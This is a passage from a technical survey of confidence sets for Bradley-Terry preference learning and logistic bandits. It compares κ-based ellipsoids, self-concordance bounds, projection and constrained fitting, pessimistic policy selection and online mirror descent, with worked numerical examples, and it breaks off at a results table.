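Since 2023 several groups have looked for ways to tighten the bound. The 2011 proof fixes the mixture before the first answer, but Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, let it change with the data. Their mixture runs over guesses about the rewards, and the learner may revise the guess for the next reward before seeing it. This keeps the game fair because the revision uses only past data. The confidence set is the intersection of an ellipsoid computed from the data and a ball given by the known limit on the length of θ*, and good guesses make it smaller. Flynn and colleagues prove that their upper confidence bounds are tighter than those of the 2011 method, and algorithms that used them did better in several hyperparameter tuning tasks.

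Much of the reduction in radius comes from handling the regularisation error differently, rather than from the martingale inequality. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) compares two ellipsoids with the same weighted norm and different radii. The older radius comes from bounding the noise with the self-normalised inequality and then adding the regularisation error by the triangle inequality, which assumes the worst case, where both errors point in the same direction. The newer radius avoids that step by directly bounding the squared distance between the true function values and the observations.

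These improvements assume that each answer is a linear function of θ plus noise. For Bradley-Terry answers the mean is σ(z·θ), and the squared-error constraint is no longer convex in θ. Martingales built from likelihood ratios suit the model better. The self-normalised theorem still applies unchanged, because it only concerns the noise.

*A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration* (2025) replaces the fixed mixture with a variational argument that lets the averaging distribution depend on the data. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) and *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) relax the assumption about the noise's tails. The noise in a yes-or-no answer can't have heavy tails, so for preference data the useful part of this work is that its bounds depend on the noise's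 variance.

### Whether the logarithm can go

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues remark that the log t in their bound cannot be removed. Whether they are right depends on the number of features.

With one feature and a fixed V₀, the log t term can shrink to log log t. Robbins and Siegmund achieved this with a mixture that puts far more weight near u = 0 than a normal distribution does. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) proves a bound of this kind for a wide class of noise, with a leading constant that matches the law of the iterated logarithm. The improvement takes many comparisons to appear. At a million comparisons, log t is 13.8 and log log t is 2.6, before including the constants that come with each.

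For several features, Whitehouse and colleagues get a squared bound that grows like the log log of V_t's largest eigenvalue plus d times the log of V_t's condition number (the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest). This bound can be tighter than the determinant bound if the learner covers all directions about equally, because the condition number then stays near 1. The determinant bound may be tighter if some directions get far less data than others.

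A learner who chooses questions adaptively can end up in that lopsided situation, and then the logarithm cannot be removed. *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) gives a construction for linear regression in continuous time. With probability 1/2 every weight is zero. Otherwise the first weight is 1 and the other d weights are random. The statistician has to estimate the first weight. The last d features follow a fixed schedule, and at each moment the design sets the first feature so that the predicted response, assuming the first weight is 1, is zero. The prediction is also zero if all weights are zero, so the responses never help distinguish the two cases. The best estimate of the first weight therefore stays at 1/2, which is always off by 1/2.

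This failure is not visible in the design matrix. With d = 10, λ = 1, a running time of 1,000 and a schedule that divides its time equally among the ten features, Lattimore's formula gives a mean squared error 9.3 times the square of the standard error that the matrix implies. For a design fixed in advance, that ratio would be about 1. With the adaptive schedule, the typical error is therefore about three standard errors, even in a single direction named before the experiment. So adaptive choice can make the d log t term necessary for one direction, not only for covering all directions at once.

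The construction is artificial, but a preference learner that keeps choosing pairs it currently rates as even follows a similar rule, and even matches are the most informative comparisons when the weights are nearly known. Lattimore's theorem is about linear regression with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't prove that textbook intervals would fail as badly for such a learner. But it does make it hard to defend using them there on the grounds that the adaptivity is mild.

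Lattimore's result also showed that two earlier papers, one of them Lattimore's own, were wrong to claim log log bounds for least squares in several dimensions. Khamaru and colleagues proved a version for discrete rounds. With two or more features and enough data, some way of choosing questions forces every estimator to have a normalised squared error of order d log n in some direction. They also propose online debiasing, which changes the estimator instead of widening the interval. It adds to the least-squares estimate a correction whose weights depend only on past data, and this restores approximate normality under weaker conditions. The resulting intervals can be narrower than valid least-squares intervals by a factor of √(log n), but the guarantee is asymptotic and holds for one direction at a time.

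The size of the bound matters more for kernel methods, which in effect use infinitely many features, because the log-determinant can then grow like a power of n. Vakili and colleagues asked in 2021 whether a bound of logarithmic size was possible in this setting. In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (November 2026) showed that it is impossible for at least one kernel. They constructed a kernel on a two-dimensional domain and an adaptive design for which the error at a point chosen in advance matches the self-normalised width up to a constant with probability at least 6/11. The question is still open for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, which are the most commonly used.

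The remaining candidate for removal is V₀, but *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem needs it. The paper studies a forecasting game in which a player predicts each outcome in turn and incurs a loss equal to the squared error. The player's regret is their total loss minus that of the best linear rule in hindsight. If the outcomes are coin flips of +1 and −1, the best prediction is always 0, and the expected regret is exactly the expected squared norm of S_t without a regulariser. Bounds on regret and bounds on self-normalised sums are therefore largely interchangeable, and a forecaster with low regret yields a confidence bound.

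Chen and colleagues find that without V₀, the expected squared norm grows like log T over T rounds when there is one feature. With two or more, it can grow in proportion to T, the worst possible rate. In the design that causes this, each question is orthogonal to the current noise sum in the V⁻¹ inner product and much longer than the last question. This can happen even if questions have length at most 1, since the early ones can be tiny. A fixed V₀ prevents it by outweighing the tiny questions until there is substantial data in their direction.

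## A first ellipsoid for the Bradley-Terry estimate

The self-normalised theorem bounds the noise sum S_t = Σ η z, but a learner needs a bound on the estimation error θ̂ − θ*. In linear regression, multiplying the noise sum by the inverse of the design matrix gives the estimation error. This doesn't work in the Bradley-Terry model because the sigmoid is nonlinear. The sigmoid is nearly flat when one option almost always wins, so a small error in a predicted probability can correspond to a large error in the reward gap. The simplest proof uses the sigmoid's smallest possible slope for every comparison, which gives an ellipsoid whose radius is roughly proportional to κ.

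### From the noise to the estimate

At the regularised estimate the gradient of the penalised log-loss is zero, so

Σ σ(z·θ̂) z + λθ̂ = Σ y z.

Apart from the regulariser, the predicted wins match the observed wins when both are weighted by z and added up. Write g(θ) = Σ σ(z·θ) z + λθ for the left-hand side at any θ. Each answer is y = σ(z·θ*) + η, so subtracting g(θ*) from both sides leaves

g(θ̂) − g(θ*) = S_t − λθ*.

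The equation is exact, and it holds however the learner chose the questions.

The next step turns a difference in predictions into a difference in weights. By the mean value theorem,

σ(z·θ̂) − σ(z·θ*) = α_z z·(θ̂ − θ*),

where α_z is the average slope of the sigmoid between the two logits. Summing over the comparisons gives

g(θ̂) − g(θ*) = G(θ̂ − θ*), with G = Σ α_z z zᵀ + λI.

G is a curvature matrix like H(θ), except that it averages each slope over the stretch between the truth and the estimate. The learner can't compute it, because it depends on θ*. But suppose every α_z is at least 1/κ. Then G is at least V/κ in every direction, where V = Σ z zᵀ + κλI, and G⁻¹ is at most κV⁻¹. Hence

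‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ √κ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_G = √κ ‖S_t − λθ*‖_{G⁻¹} ≤ κ ‖S_t − λθ*‖_{V⁻¹}.

The triangle inequality separates the noise from the regulariser. The martingale theorem, with V₀ = κλI and R = 1/2, bounds the noise part. For the other part, no eigenvalue of V is below κλ, so κλ‖θ*‖_{V⁻¹} is at most κλS/√(κλ) = S√(κλ). With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, at every round,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ β = (κ/2) √( log(det V / (κλ)^d) + 2 log(1/δ) ) + S√(κλ).

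After t comparisons the log-determinant term is at most d log(1 + t/(dκλ)).

### Where each factor comes from

The 1/2 in front of the square root is R, half the distance between the two values that the noise in an answer can take. A proof that uses only the bounds −1 and 1 on the noise gives R = 1, which doubles the term.

The factor κ is the product of two factors of √κ. One converts the error from the norm of G to the norm of V, and the other does the same for the noise. The bound is pessimistic because it combines R = 1/2, the standard deviation of the noise in an even match, with 1/κ, the slope in the most lopsided match allowed. No single comparison has both. The variance of an answer equals the slope at its logit, so comparisons with a small slope also have little noise. A proof that uses this can reduce κ to √κ.

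The term S√(κλ) comes from pulling the estimate towards zero. Setting λ = 1/κ makes the regulariser in V the identity and this term exactly S. It is then small compared with the noise term, which is 3.6κ for ten features, 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05. Faury and colleagues prove an ellipsoid of this kind as a baseline for their own method, but with κ√λ·S in place of S√(κλ). Their term is larger than necessary by a factor of √κ because their proof drops a factor of 1/√κ when it bounds λ‖θ*‖_{V⁻¹}.

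### What κ measures

κ grows exponentially with the largest logit that the learner allows.

| Largest logit S | Winning probability at that logit | Smallest slope, 1/κ | κ | Comparisons worth one even match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 57 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 405 | 101 |

The last column is κ/4, the slope at an even match divided by the slope at the edge.

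In κ comparisons of a pair at logit S, the expected number of upsets, or wins by the weaker option, is about one. The weaker option wins each comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^S), and κ = (1 + e^S)(1 + e^(−S)), so the exact expected number is 1 + e^(−S). Upsets carry nearly all the information about how large a big reward gap is, and without any, the data only show that the gap isn't small. For example, the stronger option wins 100 comparisons out of 100 with probability 78% if the logit is 6 and 16% if it is 4. This record therefore favours the larger gap by less than five to one, even though the odds of winning a single comparison differ by a factor of e², about 7.4.

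For bandits, Faury and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where users click about once in a thousand views, so κ is around 1,000. Preference data are usually less extreme. If annotators never agree more than 95% of the time, the largest logit is about 3 and κ is about 22.

But κ depends on S, which is assumed, and not on the reward gaps in the data. If no logit exceeds 2, a cautious learner who sets S to 6 instead of 2 makes the noise term about 43 times larger, ignoring a small change in the logarithm. Each extra unit of S multiplies the term by nearly e.

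### When the estimate leaves the allowed ball

The derivation assumed that α_z is at least 1/κ. This is true if θ* and θ̂ both have length at most S, because every logit between z·θ* and z·θ̂ then lies between −S and S. The true parameter θ* meets this condition by assumption, but the regularised estimate θ̂ may be longer than S.

Suppose there is one feature, with S = 1, λ = 0.1 and θ* = 1, and the same pair is compared ten times with z = 1. If the first option wins nine times, θ̂ is 2.0, which is outside the ball. The sigmoid's average slope between logits 1 and 2 is 0.150, which is less than 1/κ = 0.197, so the step from G to V/κ fails. The estimate leaves the ball whenever the first option wins at least eight times, which happens 47% of the time. This example is unfavourable because θ* is on the ball's boundary and there are few comparisons.

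Enlarging S to cover every possible estimate can make κ very large. The penalised loss at θ̂ can't exceed its value at zero, t log 2, so the length of θ̂ is at most √(2t log 2/λ). With 1,000 comparisons and λ = 1, this bound is 37, and setting S to it gives a κ above 10¹⁶.

### Projection

Filippi, Cappé and colleagues (2010), in *Parametric Bandits*, solved the problem by replacing θ̂ with an allowed parameter θ̃ whose predictions come closest to the observed wins. In the present notation, θ̃ minimises

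‖g(θ) − Σ y z‖_{V⁻¹} over all θ of length at most S.

The projection compares predictions rather than weights because the martingale theorem bounds the distance between g(θ̂) and g(θ*), which is ‖S_t − λθ*‖_{V⁻¹}, without any assumption about slopes. Moving θ̂ to the nearest point of the ball would help only if θ̂ were already known to be near θ*, which is what the proof has to show. Since θ* is in the ball, g(θ̃) is at least as close to g(θ̂) as g(θ*) is, so by the triangle inequality g(θ̃) and g(θ*) are at most 2‖S_t − λθ*‖_{V⁻¹} apart. Both θ̃ and θ* are in the ball, so the rest of the proof holds with radius 2β.

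The doubling is often avoidable. If θ̂ is in the ball, then θ̃ = θ̂ and the radius is β. If it isn't, the learner can compute the distance from g(θ̃) to Σ y z, multiply it by κ, and add the result to β. The total is at most 2β when the noise bound holds. Finding θ̃ is harder, because the minimisation is not convex in general. Filippi and colleagues report that the estimate stayed inside the allowed set in all their examples, so they never had to project.

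They also doubted that ellipsoids suit this kind of model, since the natural confidence regions can have a more complicated shape. Their algorithm directly bounds the error in each predicted probability, and the bound has the same factor κ, which they write as one over the smallest slope. The proven bounds performed poorly at moderate sample sizes, even in the linear case, so their experiments used a smaller multiplier based on an asymptotic argument. Their good results therefore don't test the version with the proven guarantee.

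### Constrained fitting

We can instead minimise the log-loss only over parameters of length at most S. The slope bound then always holds, but the exact equation for g(θ̂) − g(θ*) can fail when the estimate has length S.

Zhu and colleagues start instead from the fact that the constrained estimate has a log-loss no higher than that of θ*. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ*. The curvature of the loss is at least Σ z zᵀ/κ everywhere in the ball, so a second-order expansion around θ* gives

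(1/(2κ)) Σ (z·Δ)² ≤ S_t·Δ ≤ ‖S_t‖_{V⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_V.

We add the regulariser κλ‖Δ‖², which is at most 4κλS², and solve the quadratic inequality to get ‖Δ‖_V ≤ 2κ‖S_t‖_{V⁻¹} + 2S√(κλ). Substituting the martingale bound for the noise into the right-hand side gives 2β again.

A slightly different argument removes the factor of two. At a constrained minimum, a small step towards any other allowed parameter can't lower the loss, and θ* is an allowed parameter. If the learner keeps both the penalty and the length limit, this condition implies

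Δᵀ G Δ ≤ (S_t − λθ*)·Δ.

The left-hand side is at least ‖Δ‖²_V/κ, and Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the right-hand side by ‖S_t − λθ*‖_{V⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_V. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_V gives the original radius β. Minimising the penalised loss inside the ball is also a convex problem, so this repair seems the best.

### A dataset fixed in advance

Much preference data comes from a dataset that someone collected before fitting any reward model. Zhu and colleagues treat this case. Let Σ_D be the average of z zᵀ over n comparisons, let L limit the length of each option's feature vector, and let B limit the length of θ*. Their lemma states that, for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

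‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D + λI} ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)).

The exponents in γ appear to be misprinted. Two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L, so logits can reach 2LB, and the proof uses 2LB. With 2LB in the exponents and feature differences of length at most 1, γ equals 1/κ. For S = 6, the printed formula gives 22 instead of 405.

Multiplying by √n converts the bound to the norm of V, now with nλ as V's regulariser. The noise part is then of order κ√(d + log(1/δ)), and it has no log n. When the questions don't depend on the answers, ‖S_n‖²_{V⁻¹} is a quadratic form in independent noise terms with a fixed matrix. An inequality of Hsu and colleagues (2012) then bounds it by

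(1/4) ( d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ) ).

For ten features and δ = 0.05, this limits ‖S_n‖_{V⁻¹} to 2.6, whatever the value of n. The martingale bound with the identity as regulariser gives 3.6 after 1,000 comparisons and 4.3 after 10,000. However, the limit of 2.6 holds only for a single n chosen in advance. The lemma also leaves the constant C unspecified, so it gives a rate but can't be used to compute a set.

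### Choosing a policy by its worst case

Zhu and colleagues use the ellipsoid to choose a policy, meaning a rule that picks a response for each prompt. The obvious choice is the policy with the highest estimated reward. They instead propose pessimism, which scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the confidence set. Let x be the average feature vector of the policy's responses, minus a fixed reference vector. The score is

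x·θ̂ − β‖x‖_{V⁻¹},

with β here standing for whichever radius is valid.

If the set contains θ*, each policy's score is at most its true value relative to the reference. The best policy's score is at most 2β‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} below its true value, where x* is the best policy's x. The chosen policy scores at least as high, so its true value is at most 2β‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} below the best policy's. The data therefore need to cover only the responses of a good policy.

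An example with four options shows what can go wrong otherwise. Their features are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so the true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The dataset compares the first two options n − 1 times and the second and third only once. The second option wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does and n is large, the estimate of the first weight is almost always positive, and the greedy policy picks one of the two worst options. More comparisons of the first pair don't help estimate the first weight, because it cancels in them. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

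If a pessimistic learner uses the third option as the reference, that option scores zero. If the set contains θ*, the first two options score at most −0.9 and −1, whatever the outcome of the single comparison. The learner therefore picks the third or fourth option and loses at most 0.1. For neural reward models, where the score is hard to compute, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the common practice of keeping a trained language model close to its starting point has a similar effect.

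They also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the rate √(d/n) by more than a constant factor. This lower bound doesn't show that κ is necessary, because the hard cases in the proof have weights of length at most 1 and nearly equal rewards, which makes all their comparisons close to even.

### Comparisons chosen along the way

The quadratic-form inequality needs a fixed matrix, so it fails when earlier answers influence later questions. The derivation of β does not have this limitation. Several papers use a similar ellipsoid for dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins.

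*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) applies it to trajectories, which are sequences of actions. The paper projects the estimate as Filippi and colleagues do and, like Faury and colleagues, sets the radius to 2κ times a self-normalised bound. Here z is the difference between the features of two trajectories, so κ can be much larger. If each of ten steps can contribute 1 to the logit, the total can reach 10 and κ is about 22,000.

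Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, uses neither a regulariser nor a projection. The learner compares randomly chosen pairs until every eigenvalue of the design matrix is at least 1, and the ellipsoid is supposed to hold from then on. That condition is too weak, because with one feature, a single comparison with z = 1 satisfies it, yet the unpenalised estimate is then infinite. The proof relies on the slope bound, which applies only when the estimate is close enough to θ*, and ensuring this takes more random comparisons. Saha's second algorithm includes a longer random phase, but its length grows with the fourth power of κ. With ten features, δ = 0.05 and the largest logits that the setting allows, the formula gives more than 100 billion random comparisons.

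In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), the learner skips comparisons whose answers it can already predict well. The martingale argument still holds because the learner decides whether to ask before seeing the answer, and only the comparisons it asks about enter V. The radius is again of order κ√d, up to logarithms. Ji and colleagues assume that the slope never falls below a known positive constant. For the sigmoid, this is true only on a bounded range of logits, and their estimating equation doesn't limit the length of θ̂. The result therefore still needs a projection or a constrained fit for Bradley-Terry answers.

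## Confidence sets that use the local slope of the preference curve

The κ-based ellipsoid is computed as if every comparison were as lopsided as the assumptions allow. With S = 4, this counts only about a fourteenth of the curvature that an even match adds to the log-loss. Faury and colleagues avoid this undercount by measuring errors with the curvature matrix H(θ), which uses the slope at each comparison's own logit.

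That slope is also the variance of the answer when θ = θ*, so H(θ*) reflects both the noise and the curvature. Using H(θ*) requires a new bound on the noise and a way to relate slopes at different parameters.

### A noise bound that uses the variance

Write H* for H(θ*). Faury and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

‖S_t‖_{H*⁻¹} ≤ √λ/2 + (2/√λ) [ log( det(H*)^(1/2) λ^(−d/2) / δ ) + d log 2 ].

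This is a Bernstein-type inequality, so it uses both the variance of the noise and a bound on the noise's size. For yes-or-no answers, the self-normalised theorem of 2011 uses only the bound. The learner can't compute H*, but the determinant of H* is at most (λ + t/(4d))^d because no slope exceeds 1/4.

The proof again follows a gambler's fortune, which is now

M_t(u) = exp( u·S_t − Σ σ′(z_i·θ*) (z_i·u)² ).

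The sum is a deduction that keeps the game from favouring the gambler. In the earlier proof, the deduction was (z·u)²/8 for every comparison. Now it is (z·u)²/4 when both options are equally likely to win, but only about (z·u)²/100 when one option wins 99% of the time.

This lower charge is only enough for small bets. If the noise η and the number a both lie between −1 and 1, expanding the exponential gives

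E[exp(aη)] ≤ 1 + a² Var(η) ≤ exp(a² Var(η)),

so M_t(u) is a supermartingale. For larger a this can fail. Suppose an option wins 1% of the time and the gambler bets on it with a = 3. Each comparison then multiplies the fortune by 1.06 on average, because an upset is a much bigger surprise than the variance suggests. Since z has length at most 1, keeping u in the unit ball keeps a = z·u small enough.

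The gambler therefore can't use the full Gaussian mixture from the earlier proof. Faury and colleagues cut the normal distribution off at the unit ball, which leaves the total fortune without a simple formula, and they bound it from below instead. The best bet would be u = H*⁻¹S_t/2, but this may lie outside the ball. They use a bet in the same direction with length at most 1/2. At that bet the exponent, including the density of the initial bets, is

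(√λ/2) ‖S_t‖_{H*⁻¹} − λ/4.

The exponent in the new proof grows in proportion to the noise, whereas the exponent in the earlier proof grew with the square of the noise. The new bound therefore contains the log-determinant, while the older one contains its square root.

With a fixed λ, the new bound therefore grows like d log t instead of √(d log t). A larger λ fixes this by shortening the best bet, so the cut-off matters less. If A is the expression in square brackets, the bound is √λ/2 + 2A/√λ, which is smallest at λ = 4A, where it equals 2√A. Since A is of order d log T after T comparisons, λ has to grow at the same rate. Faury and colleagues set λ = d log T, so the learner must choose T in advance.

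For ten features, 1,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and λ = 60, the new bound is 6.9 for every value of S. With the same λ, applying the older theorem to V and multiplying by √κ bounds the same norm by 4.3 for S = 2, 9.4 for S = 4 and 25 for S = 6. Using the variance therefore gives a smaller bound only when the learner has to allow for quite lopsided comparisons.

### From the noise to a set of parameters

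The regularised estimate still satisfies g(θ̂) − g(θ*) = S_t − λθ*, where g(θ) is the sum of predicted wins weighted by z, plus λθ. No eigenvalue of H* is below λ, so the regulariser adds at most √λ S to the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, ‖g(θ̂) − g(θ*)‖_{H*⁻¹} ≤ γ at every round, where

γ = √λ (S + 1/2) + (2/√λ) [ (d/2) log(1 + t/(4dλ)) + d log 2 + log(1/δ) ].

The learner doesn't know θ*, but can test each candidate θ as if it were the truth. The candidates that pass form the confidence set

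C = { θ of length at most S : ‖g(θ) − g(θ̂)‖_{H(θ)⁻¹} ≤ γ }.

This set is defined by comparing predictions. To bound the weights, we need the matrix G from the mean value theorem, which uses the average slope α_z of the preference curve between the logits z·θ̂ and z·θ*. The κ-based proof replaced every α_z with the lower bound 1/κ. Self-concordance gives a better lower bound on α_z.

The sigmoid's second derivative is σ′(1 − 2σ), so it never exceeds σ′ in size. The logarithm of the slope therefore changes by at most 1 per unit of logit, and moving a distance x from a logit u leaves a slope of at least σ′(u)e^(−x). Averaging over a stretch of length D gives

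α ≥ σ′(u) (1 − e^(−D))/D ≥ σ′(u)/(1 + D).

If θ̂ and θ* both have length at most S, then D is at most 2S. The slope at the far end of the stretch might be exponentially smaller than at u, but the average can't be, because it includes the part near u. Summing over the comparisons shows that G is at least H(θ*)/(1 + 2S) in every direction. We can now repeat the two steps that produced κ:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{H*} ≤ √(1+2S) ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_G = √(1+2S) ‖g(θ̂) − g(θ*)‖_{G⁻¹} ≤ (1 + 2S) γ.

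The exponential factor κ has become a linear one, although γ also contains S.

If ‖θ̂‖ > S, Faury and colleagues project θ̂ onto the ball, which again doubles the confidence set's radius. Constraining the fit to the ball also avoids the doubling here, because the constrained estimate still satisfies ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_G ≤ ‖S_t − λθ*‖_{G⁻¹}.

The factor 1 + 2S is larger than necessary. It allows the slope to fall at the maximum rate over a distance of 2S, but the sigmoid is steepest at zero, so its slope can fall over only about half that distance. For S = 4, a check of all pairs of logits between −4 and 4 shows that a factor of 2.35 is enough, instead of 9.

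Suppose a learner with ten features allows for logits up to 4, but all 1,000 comparisons are in fact close to even and cover ten perpendicular directions equally. With λ = 10, which nearly minimises γ, the interval for one of these directions has a half-width of 37 with the published factor, 9.7 with the sharper one, and 21 with the κ-based ellipsoid. The published local set is therefore wider than the ellipsoid it was meant to improve on, while the sharper version is about half as wide as the ellipsoid. None of the three is useful yet, since two parameter vectors of length at most 4 can't differ by more than 8 in any direction.

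### A set that is not an ellipsoid

The bound on ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{H*} gives a confidence set containing all θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_{H(θ)} ≤ (1 + 2S)γ. This set isn't an ellipsoid because H(θ) changes with θ. It extends further in directions where the sigmoid flattens, because large reward gaps are hard to tell apart.

Suppose there is one feature, 100 comparisons with z = 1, an estimate of 2 and λ = 1. With a radius of 3, chosen for illustration, the set runs from 1.29 to 3.57, extending more than twice as far above the estimate as below it. An interval that fixes the slope at the estimate runs from 1.12 to 2.88. With neither the regulariser nor the length limit, the first set would contain every sufficiently large θ, because the slope falls towards zero faster than the squared distance grows.

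Such a set may not be convex, which makes it hard to find the largest preference difference within it. *A Tractable Online Learning Algorithm for the Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandit* (Agrawal, Tulabandhula and Avadhanula, 2020) extends the construction to shoppers who choose at most one of several products. To address this problem, it replaces the set with a convex relaxation, following an idea that Abeille and colleagues had proposed for yes-or-no answers.

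Another option is to evaluate the curvature at θ̂, which gives an ordinary ellipsoid and the exact formula for its interval widths. If θ̂ is in the ball, this costs nothing extra. The self-concordance argument works from either end of the stretch, so G is also at least H(θ̂)/(1 + 2S), and the same steps give

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{H(θ̂)} ≤ (1 + 2S) γ.

The cost appears when θ̂ may lie outside the ball. Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025), in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, prove an ellipsoid centred on the ordinary regularised estimate, with no projection or constraint. Its radius is

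√λ · u(6 + 2u³), with u = S + b/√λ,

where b is any valid bound on ‖S_t‖_{H*⁻¹}. The fourth power of u replaces the much milder dependence on S above. In the example with ten features, S = 4 and λ = 60, the radius is about 9,100, compared with 341 for an estimate inside the ball. The convenience of an unconstrained fit hardly seems worth this much.

### Errors in probabilities and errors in reward gaps

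Faury and colleagues give two bounds on the error of a predicted winning probability. For any θ in C, the simpler one is

|σ(z·θ) − σ(z·θ*)| ≤ (1/4) √(4 + 8S) √κ γ ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}.

It has √κ where the κ-based ellipsoid has κ. Filippi and colleagues had conjectured this improvement from an asymptotic argument, and this was the first proof for finite samples with adaptive questions. The more careful bound is

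|σ(z·θ) − σ(z·θ*)| ≤ (2 + 4S) γ σ′(z·θ) ‖z‖_{H(θ)⁻¹} + (1 + 2S) κ γ² ‖z‖²_{V⁻¹}.

For example, suppose the learner has compared a single pair n times, with z of length 1. Ignoring the regulariser, σ′‖z‖_{H⁻¹} equals √(σ′/n), the usual standard error of a win rate. This is at most 1/(2√n), a bound that doesn't involve κ. The second term contains κ, but it shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, as Faury and colleagues say, but it starts out large. For an even match with S = 4 and γ = 24.5, the value in the ten-feature example, it exceeds the first term until n reaches about 1.9 million. This is partly because their analysis bounds the sigmoid's second derivative by 1/4, though it never exceeds 0.097. Using the tighter bound lowers the figure to about 280,000.

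The bound that uses the local slope also depends on θ through H(θ), and some parameters in C predict a near-certain winner in earlier comparisons. The bandit algorithm therefore excludes any θ that gives a past comparison a larger logit than the confidence set allowed when the learner requested that comparison. With this restriction, the leading term of the algorithm's regret does not depend on κ.

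Neither bound applies to the error in the reward gap z·θ*, which is at most (1 + 2S)γ‖z‖_{H(θ̂)⁻¹}. This limit may be as large as (1 + 2S)γ√κ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} if all the comparisons are lopsided. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, believe that a factor of √κ is unavoidable when estimating the reward gap. Analyses of logistic bandits can move this factor into a smaller term because the expected reward in those problems is a probability.

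Their argument is informal, but a calculation for a single pair supports it. After n comparisons at logit x, the standard error of the estimated logit is about 1/√(nσ′(x)), and that of the estimated probability is about √(σ′(x)/n). For 1,000 comparisons:

| True logit | Winning probability | Standard error of the logit | Standard error of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 1.6 points |
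| 2 | 88.1% | 0.10 | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.24 | 0.4 points |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.64 | 0.2 points |

Reward gaps are estimated least accurately for the pairs whose preference probabilities are estimated most accurately. At x = S the standard error of the logit is exactly √(κ/n), and by the Cramér-Rao inequality no unbiased estimator can have a smaller one. Biased estimators also have this problem. At a logit of 4, the weaker option wins 18 of the 1,000 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. At a logit of 4.24 it wins about 14, so the data can hardly distinguish the two logits.

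But this assumes that the learner can only compare that one pair. Suppose there is one feature, θ* = 6, and the learner can also compare a pair with z = 0.4. That pair has a logit of 2.4, and each comparison of it gives five times as much information about θ* as a comparison with z = 1. After 1,000 comparisons of the z = 0.4 pair, the standard error of the larger gap is 0.29, compared with 0.64 after 1,000 comparisons with z = 1. When the learner can choose z freely, logits near 2.4 are the most informative about θ*, and the error grows in proportion to S instead of exponentially.

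So √κ is unavoidable in the worst case, where only lopsided pairs are available, but a learner with intermediate options can do much better. That improvement relies on the reward being linear and the Bradley-Terry model holding exactly, because the learner infers a large gap from smaller ones. An interval based on H(θ̂) also narrows when the reward gaps in the comparisons are smaller than the largest S allows, while one based on κ does not.

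### Estimates that use each comparison once

The sets so far require the learner to refit θ̂ to all the data. In active learning, the learner does this after every answer, and each fit takes more computation as the number of comparisons grows. Li and colleagues replace the fit with online mirror descent, which updates the estimate using only the newest comparison and a running curvature matrix K.

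In each round, the learner computes the gradient (σ(z·θ) − y)z at the current estimate. It forms a temporary matrix by adding ησ′(z·θ)z zᵀ to K, where η is a step size. It then multiplies the gradient by the inverse of this matrix and subtracts η times the result from the estimate. If the new estimate falls outside the ball, the learner projects it back. Finally, it adds σ′ z zᵀ to K, with the slope σ′ taken at the new estimate, and discards the comparison.

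The slopes in K therefore come from many different estimates, whereas H(θ̂) evaluates them all at the same one. The proof still shows that

‖θ − θ*‖_K ≤ radius of order √d (log(t/δ))²

at every round with probability at least 1 − δ, treating S as a constant. There is no κ in the radius. Since K is at least V/κ, the error in the norm of V is smaller by a factor of √κ than in the κ-based ellipsoid, up to logarithms and powers of S.

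The computation time per round doesn't grow with the number of comparisons, so the total over T rounds is proportional to T, compared with T² log T for refitting every round. The computation per round depends on the number of features, d, because K has d² entries, or about 17 million for 4,096 features.

The order-of-magnitude radius conceals large constants. If z has length at most 1, the proof sets

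η = (1/2) log 2 + S + 1 and λ = 84√2 · η(d + S).

For ten features and S = 4, λ is about 8,900, but each comparison adds at most 0.25 to the curvature. With δ = 0.05, the explicit formula in the proof gives a radius of about 2,000 after 1,000 comparisons. If every comparison were an even match in the same direction, it would still take about 400,000 comparisons to make the interval for that direction narrower than the length limit already guarantees.

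Li and colleagues tested the method on the UltraFeedback dataset, using a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 4,096 features. The labels came from GPT-4's scores of the responses, so the experiment doesn't measure how consistently people answer. They trained each method on 6,400 comparisons and averaged the results over five runs.

| Selection and fitting | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
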